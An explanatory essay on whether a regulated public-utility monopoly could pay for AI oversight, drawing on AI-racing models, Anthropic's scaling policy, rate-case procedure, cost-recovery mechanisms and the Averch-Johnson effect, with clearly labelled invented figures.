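# Regulated public-utility monopoly as a way to pay for AI oversight

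## Why look to public utilities to pay for AI oversight?

AI oversight means the work of testing, monitoring, correcting and, if necessary, stopping AI systems, along with the people and tools that do it. Much of it falls to frontier AI providers, the companies that train and sell access to the most capable general-purpose models. They pay for it from the same budgets they use to develop better models. Electricity and water companies, by contrast, are often regulated monopolies. The law keeps rivals out of their territory, and in exchange a public commission controls their service and prices, which include the costs it has approved. An electricity company can therefore pay crews to cut back trees near its lines without losing customers to a company that doesn't. The idea is that an AI provider with a regulated monopoly could pay for oversight in the same way.

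### The squeeze on a firm that has rivals

Oversight requires staff, computing power and time, and time may be the most expensive. A company earns nothing from a finished model while evaluators test it, and a competitor that tests less can reach customers first. The careful company then has less revenue to put into its next model. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on the economics of AI racing, treats it as familiar that competition leads companies to underinvest in safety. It cites a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues in which the value of being first weakens the incentive to be safe.

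Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, wrote down a version that bears directly on monopoly. Each firm buys computing power at a price r per unit and divides it between performance (an amount x) and safety (an amount y). The two purchases yield

p = B·x^β

s = A·y^α·p^(−θ)

where p is the firm's performance and s the odds that it does not cause a disaster. A and B measure how productive the firm is at each task, and α and β how quickly extra computing power pays off. The exponent θ carries the trade-off: when it is positive, a more capable system is harder to make safe. The firm's chance of winning the race, q, is its own performance divided by the total performance of all the firms. The winner takes a prize worth 1, unless there is a disaster, in which case nobody takes the prize and each firm suffers a loss d. With σ for the probability that no firm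 causes a disaster, a firm's expected payoff is

u = σq − (1 − σ)d − r(x + y)

The squeeze follows from how q, a firm's chance of winning, responds to performance. One per cent more performance raises an evenly matched firm's chance from 50 to about 50.25 per cent, but a firm already at 95 per cent gains only about 0.05 percentage points. Safety, by contrast, is worth more to a firm that is nearly certain to win, because under the payoff formula a rise in safety, σ, is worth q + d to the firm.

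Jensen and colleagues solved the model numerically for the point at which no firm gains by changing its own spending. When they made computing power cheap enough for only one firm, the probability of a safe outcome approached 1, because its rivals could no longer compete in practice and the firm could shift its focus from performance to safety. Jensen's plain summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, puts this result under the heading "Monopolies good for safety, competition encourages risk-taking".

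A small advantage can reduce safety. Unless θ is low, safety at first falls as one firm's computing costs drop below its rival's, because the lagging firm may find it worth giving up safety to catch up. Only a very large subsidy reverses this. Giving a modest advantage to the most careful firm isn't reliable either, because the less careful rival may take more risks to keep pace. When the more careful firm is the one that fears a disaster more, Jensen and colleagues found many parameter values at which helping the *less* careful firm did more for safety. On this model, a government that only partly shelters a careful AI provider from competition could reduce safety.

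Jensen and colleagues checked their claims at a finite set of parameter values but did not prove them, and their firms cannot enter or leave the race. A more serious limitation is that the monopoly result requires the prize to stay the same size however good the winning AI model is. A real provider can charge more for a better AI model, or may want one sooner, so it would still have some reason to favour performance even without a rival. Other models of AI competition do not always end in racing either. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* describes one by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms face a common hazard, and perpetual racing can be sustained when the risk is low but not when it is high.

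Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, publicly described this squeeze when explaining a change of policy. It had earlier committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, which, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, meant pausing if it could not put them in place in time. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 24 February, replaced that commitment, citing a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others pressed on, the company wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

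Anthropic still makes two conditional promises to delay "highly capable" models (for now, roughly, models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one). First, if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic will hold its own back until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. Second, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, Anthropic will delay where necessary to match their safeguards. It no longer promises to delay when a close rival is less careful, which is the case where Jensen and colleagues' model would lead one to expect the pledge to be dropped.

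Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so the policy shows that a firm expects competitive pressure but does not show that competition has already prevented a pause. The old pledge was also weaker than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by someone who pushed for the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. A company that wants looser rules for itself also has an interest in blaming its rivals. (The terms above are from version 3.0; Anthropic had reached version 3.4 by 8 July.) Anthropic itself wants third parties to govern all the relevant developers, and its proposed remedy does not include protection from competition.

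### How much oversight costs

The figures on the cost of oversight are poor. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the essayist Scott Alexander estimated it at one or two per cent of the cost of training a model. He put the yearly budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test AI models, at $5 million and $15 million, and raised the total to $25 million because companies pay higher salaries. He expected GPT-6 to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion to train, so the tests would come to a thousandth of that or less. People who work at AI companies told him that most of the cost would lie in complexity, personnel and delay, and suggested a figure ten times higher, or about one per cent. He added "maybe another 1%" for outside safety audits and checks on the location of chips. *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety* (Wilson, 2024) had already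 argued that safety testing is inexpensive relative to training.

Every step in Alexander's estimate is somebody's guess, and the largest, the multiplication by ten, relies on what unnamed staff said. The assumed training cost matters just as much. If he had assumed a $2.5 billion run, the same $25 million would have been one per cent of the cost before any multiplication. He was arguing that safety rules are cheap, and he acknowledged that his estimate might be off by a factor of ten.

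*Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a reply on the blog Strange Loop Canon, objects that nobody can separate safety work from the rest of a company in this way, because evaluators and compliance staff slow everyone else down through "coordination friction". Its example is Facebook, where the legal department has around 2,000 of the 80,000 employees but, according to the reply, strains the business far more than that 2.5 per cent suggests. The reply offers no measurement of the strain, and it overlooks that Alexander's factor of ten was supposed to cover complexity and delay. Still, the objection to expressing delay as a percentage of cost seems right, since a two-month delay matters much more when the nearest rival is a week behind than when it is a year behind.

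Alexander also priced only part of oversight: the audits, the chip checks, and tests and reports of the kind that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover. Anthropic's plans for its most capable models go well beyond this. They include logs of all critical development activity, AI systems to search those logs for signs of trouble, and long-range security research, none of which he priced.

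The case for a monopoly depends as much on the kind of burden oversight imposes as on its size. If oversight really adds only one or two per cent to costs, a rule that binds every provider equally would deal with the problem, and a monopoly would go further than necessary. If the main burden is delay, protection from competitors would help in a way that higher prices alone would not, because the loss depends on what competitors do in the meantime.

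### The utility bargain

A public utility is a business that supplies an essential service under special legal duties, often including regulated prices and a duty to serve. American law never had a mechanical test for which businesses qualify. *AI as a Public Utility* (Sitaraman, 2026) lists businesses that came under utility principles, including railways, telephones, banking, grain elevators and blacksmiths who shod horses. These businesses tend to supply services that many other activities depend on, in markets where competition does not work well.

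One cause of weak competition is natural monopoly, where one firm can supply a market more cheaply than two or more firms. Two electricity companies on one street would need two sets of wires, and the same households would have to pay for both. But a public utility need not be a monopoly. Sitaraman's list also includes airlines and trucking companies.

The oversight argument relies on one form of public utility, the regulated monopoly, in which the state grants a company an exclusive territory or licence. In return, the company must serve everyone in the territory, meet public standards of service, and charge prices that a public body sets to cover its costs plus a reasonable profit.

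Some power magnates asked for regulated monopoly themselves. Samuel Insull, the head of Chicago Edison, proposed it to the industry's trade association in a speech on 7 June 1898, which Bradley reprints on the free-market energy blog MasterResource. Insull argued mostly from the cost of capital. "Acute competition necessarily frightens the investor", he said, and interest was by far the largest part of the cost of supplying electricity. He said competing companies built duplicate plant with expensive capital and then invariably merged, leaving customers to pay for all of it. In his view, an exclusive territory would reassure lenders and so make electricity cheaper, and public control of prices would protect customers.

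Insull also wanted to keep cities from running the business themselves. According to Phenomenal World's *Governing the Grid* (2026), which quotes him writing in 1910 that "the obligations of monopoly must be accepted", the industry promoted state regulation to prevent municipal ownership. Most of his colleagues opposed the plan at first, according to Bradley, and McDonald's *Samuel Insull and the Movement for State Utility Regulatory Commissions* (1958) reports that his insistence on public control shocked contemporaries. State regulation nevertheless began in earnest about 1907 and reached almost every state by around 1920, as *Continuing Debate over the Economic Origins of Electric Utility Regulation* recounts.

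The benefit to customers is less clear. Hausman and Neufeld (2002), in *The Market for Capital and the Origins of State Regulation*, used data on individual firms' bonds from 1910 to 1919 and found that state regulation lowered borrowing costs only slightly. An earlier study by Jarrell had found that electricity prices fell more slowly in the states that adopted regulation before 1917, which suggests that regulators favored the companies. Lyon and Wilson (2012), in *Capture or contract*, offer the alternative possibility that state commissions protected investors better than city franchises had, so companies could safely invest in plant.

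### The argument in four premises

Applied to AI, the case for the regulated monopoly comes to this:

1. The law shelters an AI provider from rivals, so that it does not lose its market by spending on oversight.
2. Shelter creates a surplus, because customers with nowhere else to go will pay more than the bare cost of the service.
3. The regulator can direct that surplus to oversight.
4. The money then buys oversight that works, in the sense that it finds faults in AI systems and leads someone to correct or stop them.

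All four premises have to hold. The surplus in the second is the gap between cost and what customers would pay, whether or not the company collects it as profit. A commission that sets prices strictly at cost can still use that gap by approving an oversight budget and adding it to customers' bills. The fourth premise is separate from the third because a commission can check that a company has hired a hundred evaluators far more easily than it can check whether they would catch a dangerous model.

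The third premise takes the place of an assumption in Jensen and colleagues' model, in which the sheltered firm turned to safety voluntarily because it feared the disaster and had little else to gain from its cheap computing power. A real company has shareholders, who may prefer the surplus as dividends, and managers, who may prefer larger staffs and an easier life. Regulation alone does not prevent this. According to an analysis cited by Phenomenal World, investor-owned electricity companies in the United States, which distribute power as regulated monopolies, kept about fifteen cents of every dollar they collected in 2025 as profit, up from thirteen over the preceding four years.

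## How do regulated prices pay for safety?

A public commission sets a regulated monopoly's prices in a rate case, a proceeding that is part audit and part trial. An AI provider under this system would have to get its oversight budget approved in that proceeding, arguing against people whose job is to keep prices down.

### From filing to order

Most cases begin when a company files a request for higher prices, with supporting accounts and written testimony. Customers and regulators can also start one. Jamison, in *Rate of Return Regulation*, notes that regulators review prices when they suspect, or a consumer group claims, that a company is earning more than its cost of capital, which is the return investors need to finance it.

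The accounts cover a test year, whose costs and sales stand in for those of the years when the new prices will apply. *Revenue Requirement 101* (Kruger and Schulz, 2022) describes three kinds of test year: a past year as it happened, a past year adjusted for changes that are already certain, and a forecast of a future year. Wisconsin uses a forecast, according to the Public Service Commission of Wisconsin's *Revenue Requirement*.

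The choice between a past year and a forecast matters when a cost is growing, as the cost of AI oversight probably would be. Rates based on a past year cover only the evaluators the company had already hired, so a company that wanted to double their number would have to pay the new ones itself until the next rate case. A forecast can include the new evaluators, but it can also include spending that the company never carries out, and Jamison warns that customers may then pay a return on equipment that does not exist.

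The commission's staff usually examine the filing. A state commission typically has three to seven members, appointed or elected, and employs accountants, engineers, economists and lawyers, according to *Electricity Regulation in the US* (2018). In some states the members hear the evidence themselves; in others a hearing officer hears it and drafts an order for them. Most states also have a consumer advocate, a public office that represents customers in these cases and has some money to hire experts.

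Kruger and Schulz, writing for such advocates, recommend comparing each expense with earlier years and investigating large changes. They suggest questioning items such as bonuses tied to financial results, directors' travel, corporate aircraft and the portion of trade-association dues that funds lobbying. If the commission rejects an expense, shareholders pay for it.

An AI provider's oversight budget would face the same treatment, and a sudden increase in it would attract attention. Customers would pay for the evaluators, but much of the benefit would go to other people whom a dangerous model might harm. The advocate doesn't represent those people, so an advocate who did the job well could press for less oversight than the public as a whole would want.

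At the end of the case, the commission issues an order. The order sets the total the company may collect in a year, divides that total among classes of customers, such as households and factories, and sets prices to raise each share. Either side can appeal to the courts.

### The revenue formula

The yearly total is the revenue requirement:

revenue requirement = operating expenses + depreciation + taxes + (allowed return × rate base)

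Operating expenses are yearly costs such as wages. The rate base is the capital that investors have put into the business, less the depreciation already charged. Depreciation repays investors the price of an asset over its working life. The allowed return pays them for tying up their money in the meantime, so it must cover both interest to lenders and profit to shareholders.

Customers normally repay a utility's operating expenses without markup (American Affairs, *How Will Data Centers Pay for Power?*). At San Diego Gas & Electric, about half of the revenue requirement was operating expenses, about a quarter was depreciation, and the rest was interest, profit and income tax (Ellis 2025, *Rate of Return Equals Cost of Capital*).

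A company and its regulator can put very different numbers into the formula. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Power Commission v. Hope Natural Gas Co* (1944) describes a dispute that began in 1938, when the cities of Cleveland and Akron complained about the prices of Hope Natural Gas, a West Virginia company whose gas reached them through an affiliate. The federal commission put the original cost of Hope's interstate plant at $52.0 million. It subtracted $22.3 million for wear and used-up gas reserves, then added $4.1 million for working capital, planned additions and undeveloped land, which gave a rate base of $33.7 million. At an allowed return of 6.5 per cent, the company could earn $2.19 million a year. Hope had asked for at least 8 per cent on $66 million, or $5.28 million. The commission used 1940 as its test year and ordered Hope to cut its prices by at least $3.6 million a year.

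Part of the dispute was over what counts as an investment. Until 1923 Hope treated the cost of drilling wells as an operating expense, as other gas companies did. West Virginia's regulators then told it to treat drilling as an investment. In the rate case Hope tried to add $12.6 million of its earlier drilling costs to the rate base, and the commission refused because customers would have paid for the same wells twice.

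A commission for AI would also have to decide whether training runs and safety research are each a yearly expense or a multi-year investment. The provider would earn a return only on what the commission classed as investment.

### What the courts require

The U.S. Constitution sets a minimum for regulated prices, because a price that is too low takes the owners' property without compensation. In *Bluefield Water Works v. Public Service Commission of West Virginia* (1923), the Supreme Court held that a return of 6 per cent on $460,000 was too low for a water company. Investors in a utility were entitled to what they could earn in other businesses with similar risks, but not to the profits of "speculative ventures". The return also had to be enough for an efficiently managed company to keep its credit and raise money.

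*Bluefield* also required commissions to consider what the plant would cost to build at current prices. The Court gave up that approach in *Hope*. It reasoned that value can't be the starting point, because the value of a business depends on its earnings, which depend on the prices the commission is about to set. The Natural Gas Act required prices to be "just and reasonable", and the Court said it would judge that by the overall result: "It is not theory but the impact of the rate order which counts." The order would stand if the company could operate successfully, attract capital and compensate its investors for their risk.

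An AI provider's rate base could reflect what the company had spent on data centres and models rather than its stock market value. Investors who bought in at a speculative price could not insist on a return on that price. Nothing in *Bluefield* or *Hope* prevents a commission from approving a generous oversight budget, provided that customers pay for it.

A commission may not have the authority to make customers pay for AI oversight, because commissions have only the powers that legislatures grant them. In *Hope*, West Virginia argued that lower gas prices would hurt its tax revenue and its efforts to conserve gas. The Court concluded from the history of the Act that Congress had not authorized the commission to consider those effects. An expense also generally has to be a legitimate cost of providing the service. Testing whether a chatbot gives customers correct answers would easily qualify,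 but testing whether a model could help a stranger attack a hospital's computers is harder to describe as a service to those customers. Pennsylvania requires utilities to provide "safe" service, but legislators writing a law for AI would have to specify whose safety it covers.

### Prudent, used and useful

Before a cost enters the rate base, many commissions apply two tests. Spending is prudent if it was reasonable, usually judged by what managers knew at the time. Jamison notes that some regulators also ask whether managers responded well to later events. An asset is "used and useful" if it is in service and customers need it. If a company runs too many lines into one neighbourhood, the commission can exclude the unneeded ones even if all of them are in use.

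The two tests can give opposite answers, as they did in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Duquesne Light Co. v. Barasch* (1989). Duquesne Light, a Pennsylvania electricity company, joined a plan in 1967 to build seven nuclear units. In 1980, after the Arab oil embargo and the accident at Three Mile Island, the partners cancelled four of them. Pennsylvania's commission found that every decision had been prudent, including the decision to stop, and let Duquesne recover its $35 million in costs over ten years. The state's consumer advocate objected, citing a new law that said customers should not pay for a facility until it was used and useful. Pennsylvania's highest court agreed.

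The U.S. Supreme Court upheld that result. Losing the money would lower Duquesne's yearly allowance by only 0.4 per cent, and nobody had shown that the total was unreasonable. But the Court warned that a state could not arbitrarily switch between methods so that investors paid for bad investments but never gained from good ones.

An AI provider would lose money under a strict used-and-useful test for acting on what its evaluators found. If it trains a model and scraps it because evaluators find it dangerous, the model is never in service, so the company loses everything it spent on training. If it releases the model instead, the cost can go into the rate base. A single training run could also be a much larger share of an AI provider's capital than the cancelled plants were of Duquesne's.

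A commission could avoid this by asking only whether the decision to train the model was prudent. It could also let the company recover the cost over several years without earning a return on it, as Pennsylvania had done with some earlier losses. (In 1985 the state authorised its commission to allow recovery for cancelled plants again.) Even the strict Pennsylvania law made an exception for investments needed to improve safety at existing facilities, if they neither brought in revenue nor reduced expenses. A legislature could write a similar exception for AI models that a company withholds for safety reasons.

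### An invented AI provider

The following figures are invented. An AI provider with a regulated monopoly has a rate base of $100 billion and a cost of capital of 7 per cent. The commission allows it a return of 9 per cent. Depreciation is $20 billion a year and operating expenses are $30 billion. Ignoring tax, its revenue requirement is

$30bn + $20bn + (9% × $100bn) = $59bn

Shareholders receive a return of $9 billion a year, $2 billion more than the $7 billion needed to attract their investment.

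A gap between the two percentages is plausible, though its size is disputed. Ellis found that American regulators allowed utility shareholders an average return of 9.6 per cent in the first half of 2023, while investment firms expected an average of 6.7 per cent from the stock market as a whole, which is riskier. Ellis was arguing for lower returns, and forecasts by investment firms are a rough guide to what shareholders require. Still, even the highest of the 34 forecasts was 8.3 per cent. (His figures are for shareholders' money alone, whereas the invented ones cover debt as well.)

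Now the provider proposes to spend another $1 billion a year on human reviewers, who check what its models do. The commission approves, and the revenue requirement rises to $60 billion. Customers pay the whole cost, so the company's profit stays the same. No rival can win its customers by doing without reviewers.

An ordinary rate order approves an amount of revenue but doesn't oblige the company to spend each part of it as planned. The Wyoming Legislature's *Regulated Utility Annual Revenue Requirements* (2023) describes the revenue requirement as traditionally a "one-time calculation", made in a rate case, with several years between cases. If the provider dismisses the reviewers a month after the order, it still collects $60 billion and keeps the extra $1 billion a year, or $3 billion over three years. The extra $1 billion would increase what shareholders receive each year above the cost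 of capital by half.

Regulators often regard this delay as useful because it rewards a company for finding savings. With oversight, it is much harder to tell whether a company has become more efficient or is doing less, because the accounts look the same whether it has found a better way to review its models or has stopped reviewing them.

A commission also can't always get the money back. The federal commission found that Hope had overcharged one customer by $3.2 million in 1940 alone, but it had no power under the Act to order repayment. A commission can lower future prices in the next case, but this may make oversight worse. If the company employed no additional reviewers in the test year, the $1 billion is dropped from the revenue requirement, and the company has to ask for it again before customers will pay for them.

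Delay also means that if a new model turns out to need twice as many reviewers, the provider must pay for them itself until prices change. In *Hope*, nearly four years passed between the cities' complaint and the commission's order. Ordinary rate cases are now much quicker, but they still take months, and companies release new AI models within months of each other.

Equipment, by contrast, can earn shareholders more than their cost of capital. Suppose the provider spends $1 billion on monitoring hardware that will last five years. In the first year customers pay $200 million in depreciation and $90 million in return, so the revenue requirement rises by $290 million. Investors needed a return of only $70 million, so shareholders receive about $20 million above their cost of capital. The return shrinks as the hardware depreciates. If the commission resets prices every year to match, customers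 pay $1.27 billion over the five years and shareholders gain about $60 million. A company choosing between reviewers and hardware therefore has a reason to prefer hardware even where reviewers would do the job better.

Monitoring hardware is harder to cut once the company has bought it, because most of the money is already spent. But someone has to read what the hardware records, and that person's salary is an operating expense that the company can still cut.

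Delaying a release for testing costs a company less when it has no rival to overtake it. Its main cost is financing the money tied up in the finished model. Utilities already recover this kind of cost when they build power stations, by adding up the financing costs during construction and putting them into the rate base when the station opens. If a commission treated testing as part of construction, waiting six months to release a $10 billion model would add about $350 million to the rate base at a 7 per cent cost of capital. The provider would recover that sum from customers, plus a return. The consumer advocate could still argue that six months was imprudently long.

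### Tying the money to its purpose

Commissions have several ways to stop a company from keeping money that it collected for a particular job but didn't spend on it. A *cost tracker* is a separate charge that rises or falls with the company's actual spending between rate cases. If the invented provider cut its spending on reviewers from $1 billion to $400 million, the charge would also fall from $1 billion to $400 million. The company could no longer profit by dismissing reviewers, and it could hire more when a new model needed them.

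A tracker, though, lets the company decide how much to spend, and the company earns nothing extra by spending more. It also has less reason to avoid waste, because customers cover the cost. Knowledge Problem's *Paying for Power in the Age of AI* describes a hearing in the summer of 2024 at which state commissioners asked why trackers on electricity bills had surged. If an AI provider could pass on any oversight cost, somebody would need to check that the reviewers it paid for were good and not just expensive.

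A *one-way balancing account* ring-fences an amount that the regulator sets in advance. The company collects, say, $1 billion from customers for reviewers, records what it spends on them, and returns whatever is left. If it spends more, shareholders pay the difference. California has used such an account for Pacific Gas and Electric's tree clearing around power lines.

The company can't gain by underspending, but it has no reason to exceed the $1 billion, even if the models become more dangerous. It also decides which costs to charge to the account. An engineer who spends one day a week on safety and four on making the product faster could appear in the account as a full-time reviewer, so the commission would need to audit the work as well as the total spent. Since unspent money goes back to customers, the company may prefer to use up the budget on whatever is easiest to buy.

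Some commissions try to make a desirable expense profitable by treating it as an asset. Energy-efficiency programmes are the usual example. An electricity company that helps customers insulate their homes loses sales, and if the spending counts as an operating expense, the company earns no return to offset the loss. Some states let the company put the spending into its rate base and recover it over several years with a return. Other deferred costs can go into the rate base too, and *How do you determine the revenue requirement?*, a guide from CAREC, an economic cooperation programme for Central Asia, lists environmental costs and damage from extraordinary weather among them.

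If the invented provider treated the $1 billion it spends on reviewers each year as an asset with a five-year life, customers would pay only $0.29 billion in the first year, as they did for the hardware. But the provider would add another $1 billion to the rate base every year. By the fifth year, customers would be paying $1.27 billion a year for $1 billion of reviewers, and shareholders would be earning about $60 million above their cost of capital. This would remove the company's reason to prefer hardware, but at a considerable cost to customers.

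Including the cost of reviewers in regulated prices doesn't make the company employ them. If the commission has based prices on a forecast, the company can fail to hire the reviewers and keep collecting the money until the next rate case, unless a balancing account covers it. Illinois raises or lowers a utility's return on its efficiency programmes according to how much energy the company saves. A similar rule for AI would need a measure of successful oversight. The number of faults that reviewers found would be a poor measure, since it would also rise if the models got worse.

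*Nuclear decommissioning trusts* hold money entirely outside the company's control. Dismantling a reactor and cleaning up the site is expensive, and the work comes after the plant has stopped earning money. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, therefore requires owners to show that they will have the funds. A regulated company can collect the money from customers in instalments and pay it into a trust. Federal rules restrict what the trust may pay for, so managers cannot simply take the money for dividends or a new plant.

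The trust protects the money paid into it, but that money may not be enough. Someone has to estimate the cost decades in advance, the investments may do badly, and a plant may close early. If a trust needed $10 billion and collected $1 billion a year, a closure after six years would leave it with $6 billion plus investment returns. The company usually still plans the work and chooses the contractors.

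For an AI provider, a trust would suit costs that continue after the company fails, such as protecting dangerous models from theft or monitoring the systems that customers still run. It could also pay outside evaluators each year while the company operates. The provider could not cut the evaluators' pay, but it would still control their access to its models unless the law required it to grant access.

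## Does a guaranteed return lead to overspending on capital?

If a regulated company's allowed return is higher than its cost of capital, shareholders can gain when the company uses a machine for work that people would have done more cheaply. In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson concluded that a profit-seeking monopolist in that position would use too much capital relative to labour, which economists now call the Averch-Johnson effect. Oversight of AI needs both people and machines, so the effect could change what customers pay for.

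Commissions set prices that should produce the allowed return, but they don't guarantee it, and the company may earn more or less. In the model, however, the commission holds the company to its allowed return at all times.

### The Averch-Johnson model

The company chooses an amount of capital, K, and an amount of labour, L. Together they determine how much it can produce and therefore its revenue, R(K,L). Each unit of labour costs a wage w, and each dollar of capital costs r a year, the return that investors need. An unregulated monopolist would choose K and L to make its profit as large as possible:

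R(K,L) − wL − rK

Regulation adds a limit. What the company has left after paying wages, divided by its capital, may not exceed the allowed return s:

(R − wL)/K ≤ s, where s is greater than r

When the company earns the highest return the commission allows, its profit above the cost of capital is (s − r)K, where s is the allowed return, r is the cost of capital and K is the amount of capital. If investors need 7 per cent and the commission allows 9 per cent, the company makes an extra two cents a year on every dollar of capital, so it makes more by owning more. It can't expand forever, because at some point its customers will not pay enough for it to earn 9 per cent on everything it owns.

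To find where the company stops, Lavado and Hua (2004), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Averch-Johnson Effect in Electricity Generation Plants*, use the standard method of attaching the limit to the profit formula with a multiplier, λ:

R − wL − rK − λ(R − wL − sK)

The multiplier is the extra profit the company would make if the commission let it collect one dollar more than the limit. It is zero if the limit makes no difference to the company and lies between 0 and 1 if it does. At the most profitable point, a small change in labour or capital leaves the whole expression unchanged. Writing R_L for the revenue that one more unit of labour brings in, and R_K for the revenue from one more dollar of capital, this gives

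R_L = w

R_K = r − λ(s − r)/(1 − λ)

The company hires until the last worker brings in just enough to cover the wage, as an unregulated company would. But it keeps buying capital even after the last dollar spent brings in less than r, the true cost of capital. It therefore chooses the mix of capital and labour that would be cheapest if capital cost less than it does.

Suppose r is 7 per cent, s is 9 per cent and λ is 0.5. The company then acts as if capital cost

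7% − 0.5 × 2%/0.5 = 5%

How much this matters depends on how easily capital can replace labour. A company whose output is Q = √(KL) produces a given output most cheaply by spending equal amounts on capital and labour. If it spends $7 billion a year on each and capital costs 7 per cent a year, it uses $100 billion of capital. If it instead acts as if capital cost 5 per cent, it multiplies its capital by √(7/5) and its labour by √(5/7), which means about 18 per cent more capital and 15 per cent less labour. The true cost of the same output rises from $14 billion to about $14.2 billion a year, or by 1.4 per cent.

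With the cheapest mix of capital and labour, customers would pay $7 billion for labour and $9 billion for capital, including $2 billion above the cost of capital. The distorted mix adds nearly $0.6 billion, of which $0.2 billion is waste and the rest is additional profit. In this example, the generous return costs customers far more than the wrong mix of capital and labour.

In the model, a commission that lowers s toward r makes the bias worse, as *The Averch-Johnson Effect*, a set of lecture notes on the economics of monopoly, points out. The formula for R_K is misleading here because lowering s also raises λ, and the rise more than offsets the smaller gap between s and r.

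For example, a hypothetical company earns 13 per cent on its capital after wages, minus one percentage point for every $30 billion of capital it owns. The return falls because the company has to lower its prices to sell more. Its cost of capital is 7 per cent.

| Allowed return | Capital it chooses | Revenue after wages from the last dollar of capital | λ | Yearly profit above the cost of capital |
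|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $90bn | 7 cents | 0 | $2.7bn |
| 9% | $120bn | 5 cents | 0.5 | $2.4bn |
| 8% | $150bn | 3 cents | 0.8 | $1.5bn |

At 10 per cent the limit has no effect, because an unregulated monopolist would choose the same amount of capital. As the commission lowers the allowed return, the company earns less on each dollar of capital and tries to make up for it by investing more. Some of the additional capital serves additional customers, so not all of it is waste. If the allowed return falls to 7 per cent, the company makes no profit above its cost of capital whatever it does, and has no financial reason to prefer one mix of inputs to another.

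According to the lecture notes, a regulated company also need not use more capital per worker than an unregulated monopolist, or produce more, though the result is often stated in these ways. Averch and Johnson compare the regulated company's production method with the cheapest way of producing the same output.

### Why the model does not predict gold-plating

Critics often accuse utilities of gold-plating, which means buying equipment that is needlessly expensive or does nothing at all. The Averch-Johnson model does not predict this, even though a company that earns a return on everything it owns might seem to have a reason to do it.

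A useless machine adds as much to the rate base as a useful one that costs the same, but it brings in no revenue. To earn its allowed return of 9 per cent, the company in the table needs nine cents a year, after wages, for every dollar it adds. A dollar spent on useful machines brings in five of those cents itself, while a dollar spent on useless ones brings in none, so the company can afford fewer useless machines.

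*The Averch-Johnson Effect* suggests an exception when producing more would lower prices enough to reduce total revenue. The company might then buy unproductive equipment to enlarge its rate base without increasing output. But it could do better by dismissing some workers, which would save their wages and raise revenue. It would keep doing so until the last worker added as much revenue as the wage, and by then more output would increase revenue again.

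Real companies may still gold-plate. Engineers may want the most reliable equipment because they are blamed for failures, and managers may like new buildings. The Averch-Johnson effect doesn't explain these motives, and they need a different remedy. An auditor can spot an idle machine, but under the Averch-Johnson effect every machine is in use, so to find the waste the auditor has to know that workers could have done the same job for less.

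### When the bias should be weak

The effect depends on whether the company can replace labour with capital. This is hard to do with a power line, because more wire does not much reduce the number of people needed to maintain it. Léon Courville, who published one of the first tests of the effect in 1974, thought that electricity transmission and distribution used capital and labour in fixed proportions. Lavado and Hua explain that he therefore expected to find the effect only in power stations.

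Marginal projects are also less attractive because a commission may exclude imprudent or unneeded equipment from the rate base. Delay between rate cases has a similar effect, because the company earns nothing extra on new equipment until the commission sets new prices.

In 1974, the economist Paul Joskow proposed a rival account based on delay, which *A Test of Two Views of the Regulatory Mechanism* (Israilevich and Kowalewski, 1987) describes in detail. In Joskow's view, commissions mainly want to avoid conflict, and customers complain much more about rising prices than about high profits. While a utility's costs are falling, it can leave its prices alone and earn almost any profit, so it has good reason to be efficient. When costs rise, it has to ask repeatedly for higher prices, and each request brings its return under review. Joskow expected the Averch-Johnson bias to matter mostly when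 costs were rising.

Finally, the guarantee encourages overspending only if the allowed return exceeds the cost of capital. If the return is lower, the company loses money on every dollar it invests, and it will put off even useful projects when its duty to serve allows. Interest rates can rise quickly while the allowed return stays fixed, so a company may go from investing too much to investing too little without any change in the rules.

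### Tests on power stations

Economists can't observe how much capital a utility would have used if it had minimised its costs. Courville estimated it for 105 American power plants. He fitted a formula relating each plant's output to its capital, labour and fuel, and used it to calculate how much output an additional unit of each input would add. In a plant that minimises costs, an extra dollar spent on any input adds the same amount of output. Courville found that an extra dollar spent on capital added less than one spent on other inputs, which means that the plants had too much capital.

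A weakness of Courville's method is that any error in the formula looks like a mistake by the company. For six of the 105 plants, the calculated minimum cost was higher than what the plant actually spent, which is impossible. Courville wrote that a completely satisfactory measure of the excess cost was hard to obtain.

Robert Spann in 1974 and Thomas Cowing in 1978 also found that companies used too much capital, using variations on the model. *An Empirical Test of Regulatory Effects* (Petersen, 1975) tested how companies responded to the commission's strictness. Across three measures of regulatory policy in electricity production, lower allowed returns went with higher costs and a larger share of costs going to capital. This matches the pattern in the table above, and it is a more distinctive prediction than too much capital alone, which bad forecasts of demand could also explain.

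The results did not all agree. Nelson and Wohar's 1983 study found no bias towards capital. Israilevich and Kowalewski point out that the earlier studies tested the Averch-Johnson effect only against the possibility of no bias. Those studies therefore could not show whether a different account of regulation would fit the data better.

Israilevich and Kowalewski, economists at the Federal Reserve Banks of Chicago and Cleveland, compared the model with Joskow's account using data on Ohio's seven main electricity companies from 1965 to 1982. All seven burned coal and were regulated by the same commission, so differences in technology and regulation were less likely to distort the results. Rate cases were rare in the late 1960s, when average costs were falling, and became frequent after 1975, when costs rose fast.

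They reasoned that if Averch and Johnson were right, regulation should have made the companies equally inefficient throughout the period, because the commission in that model always enforces its limit. If Joskow was right, the inefficiency should have been greater after 1973. They estimated that regulation raised costs by an average of about 67 per cent from 1965 to 1973 and about 83 per cent from 1974 to 1982, and concluded that the evidence favoured Joskow.

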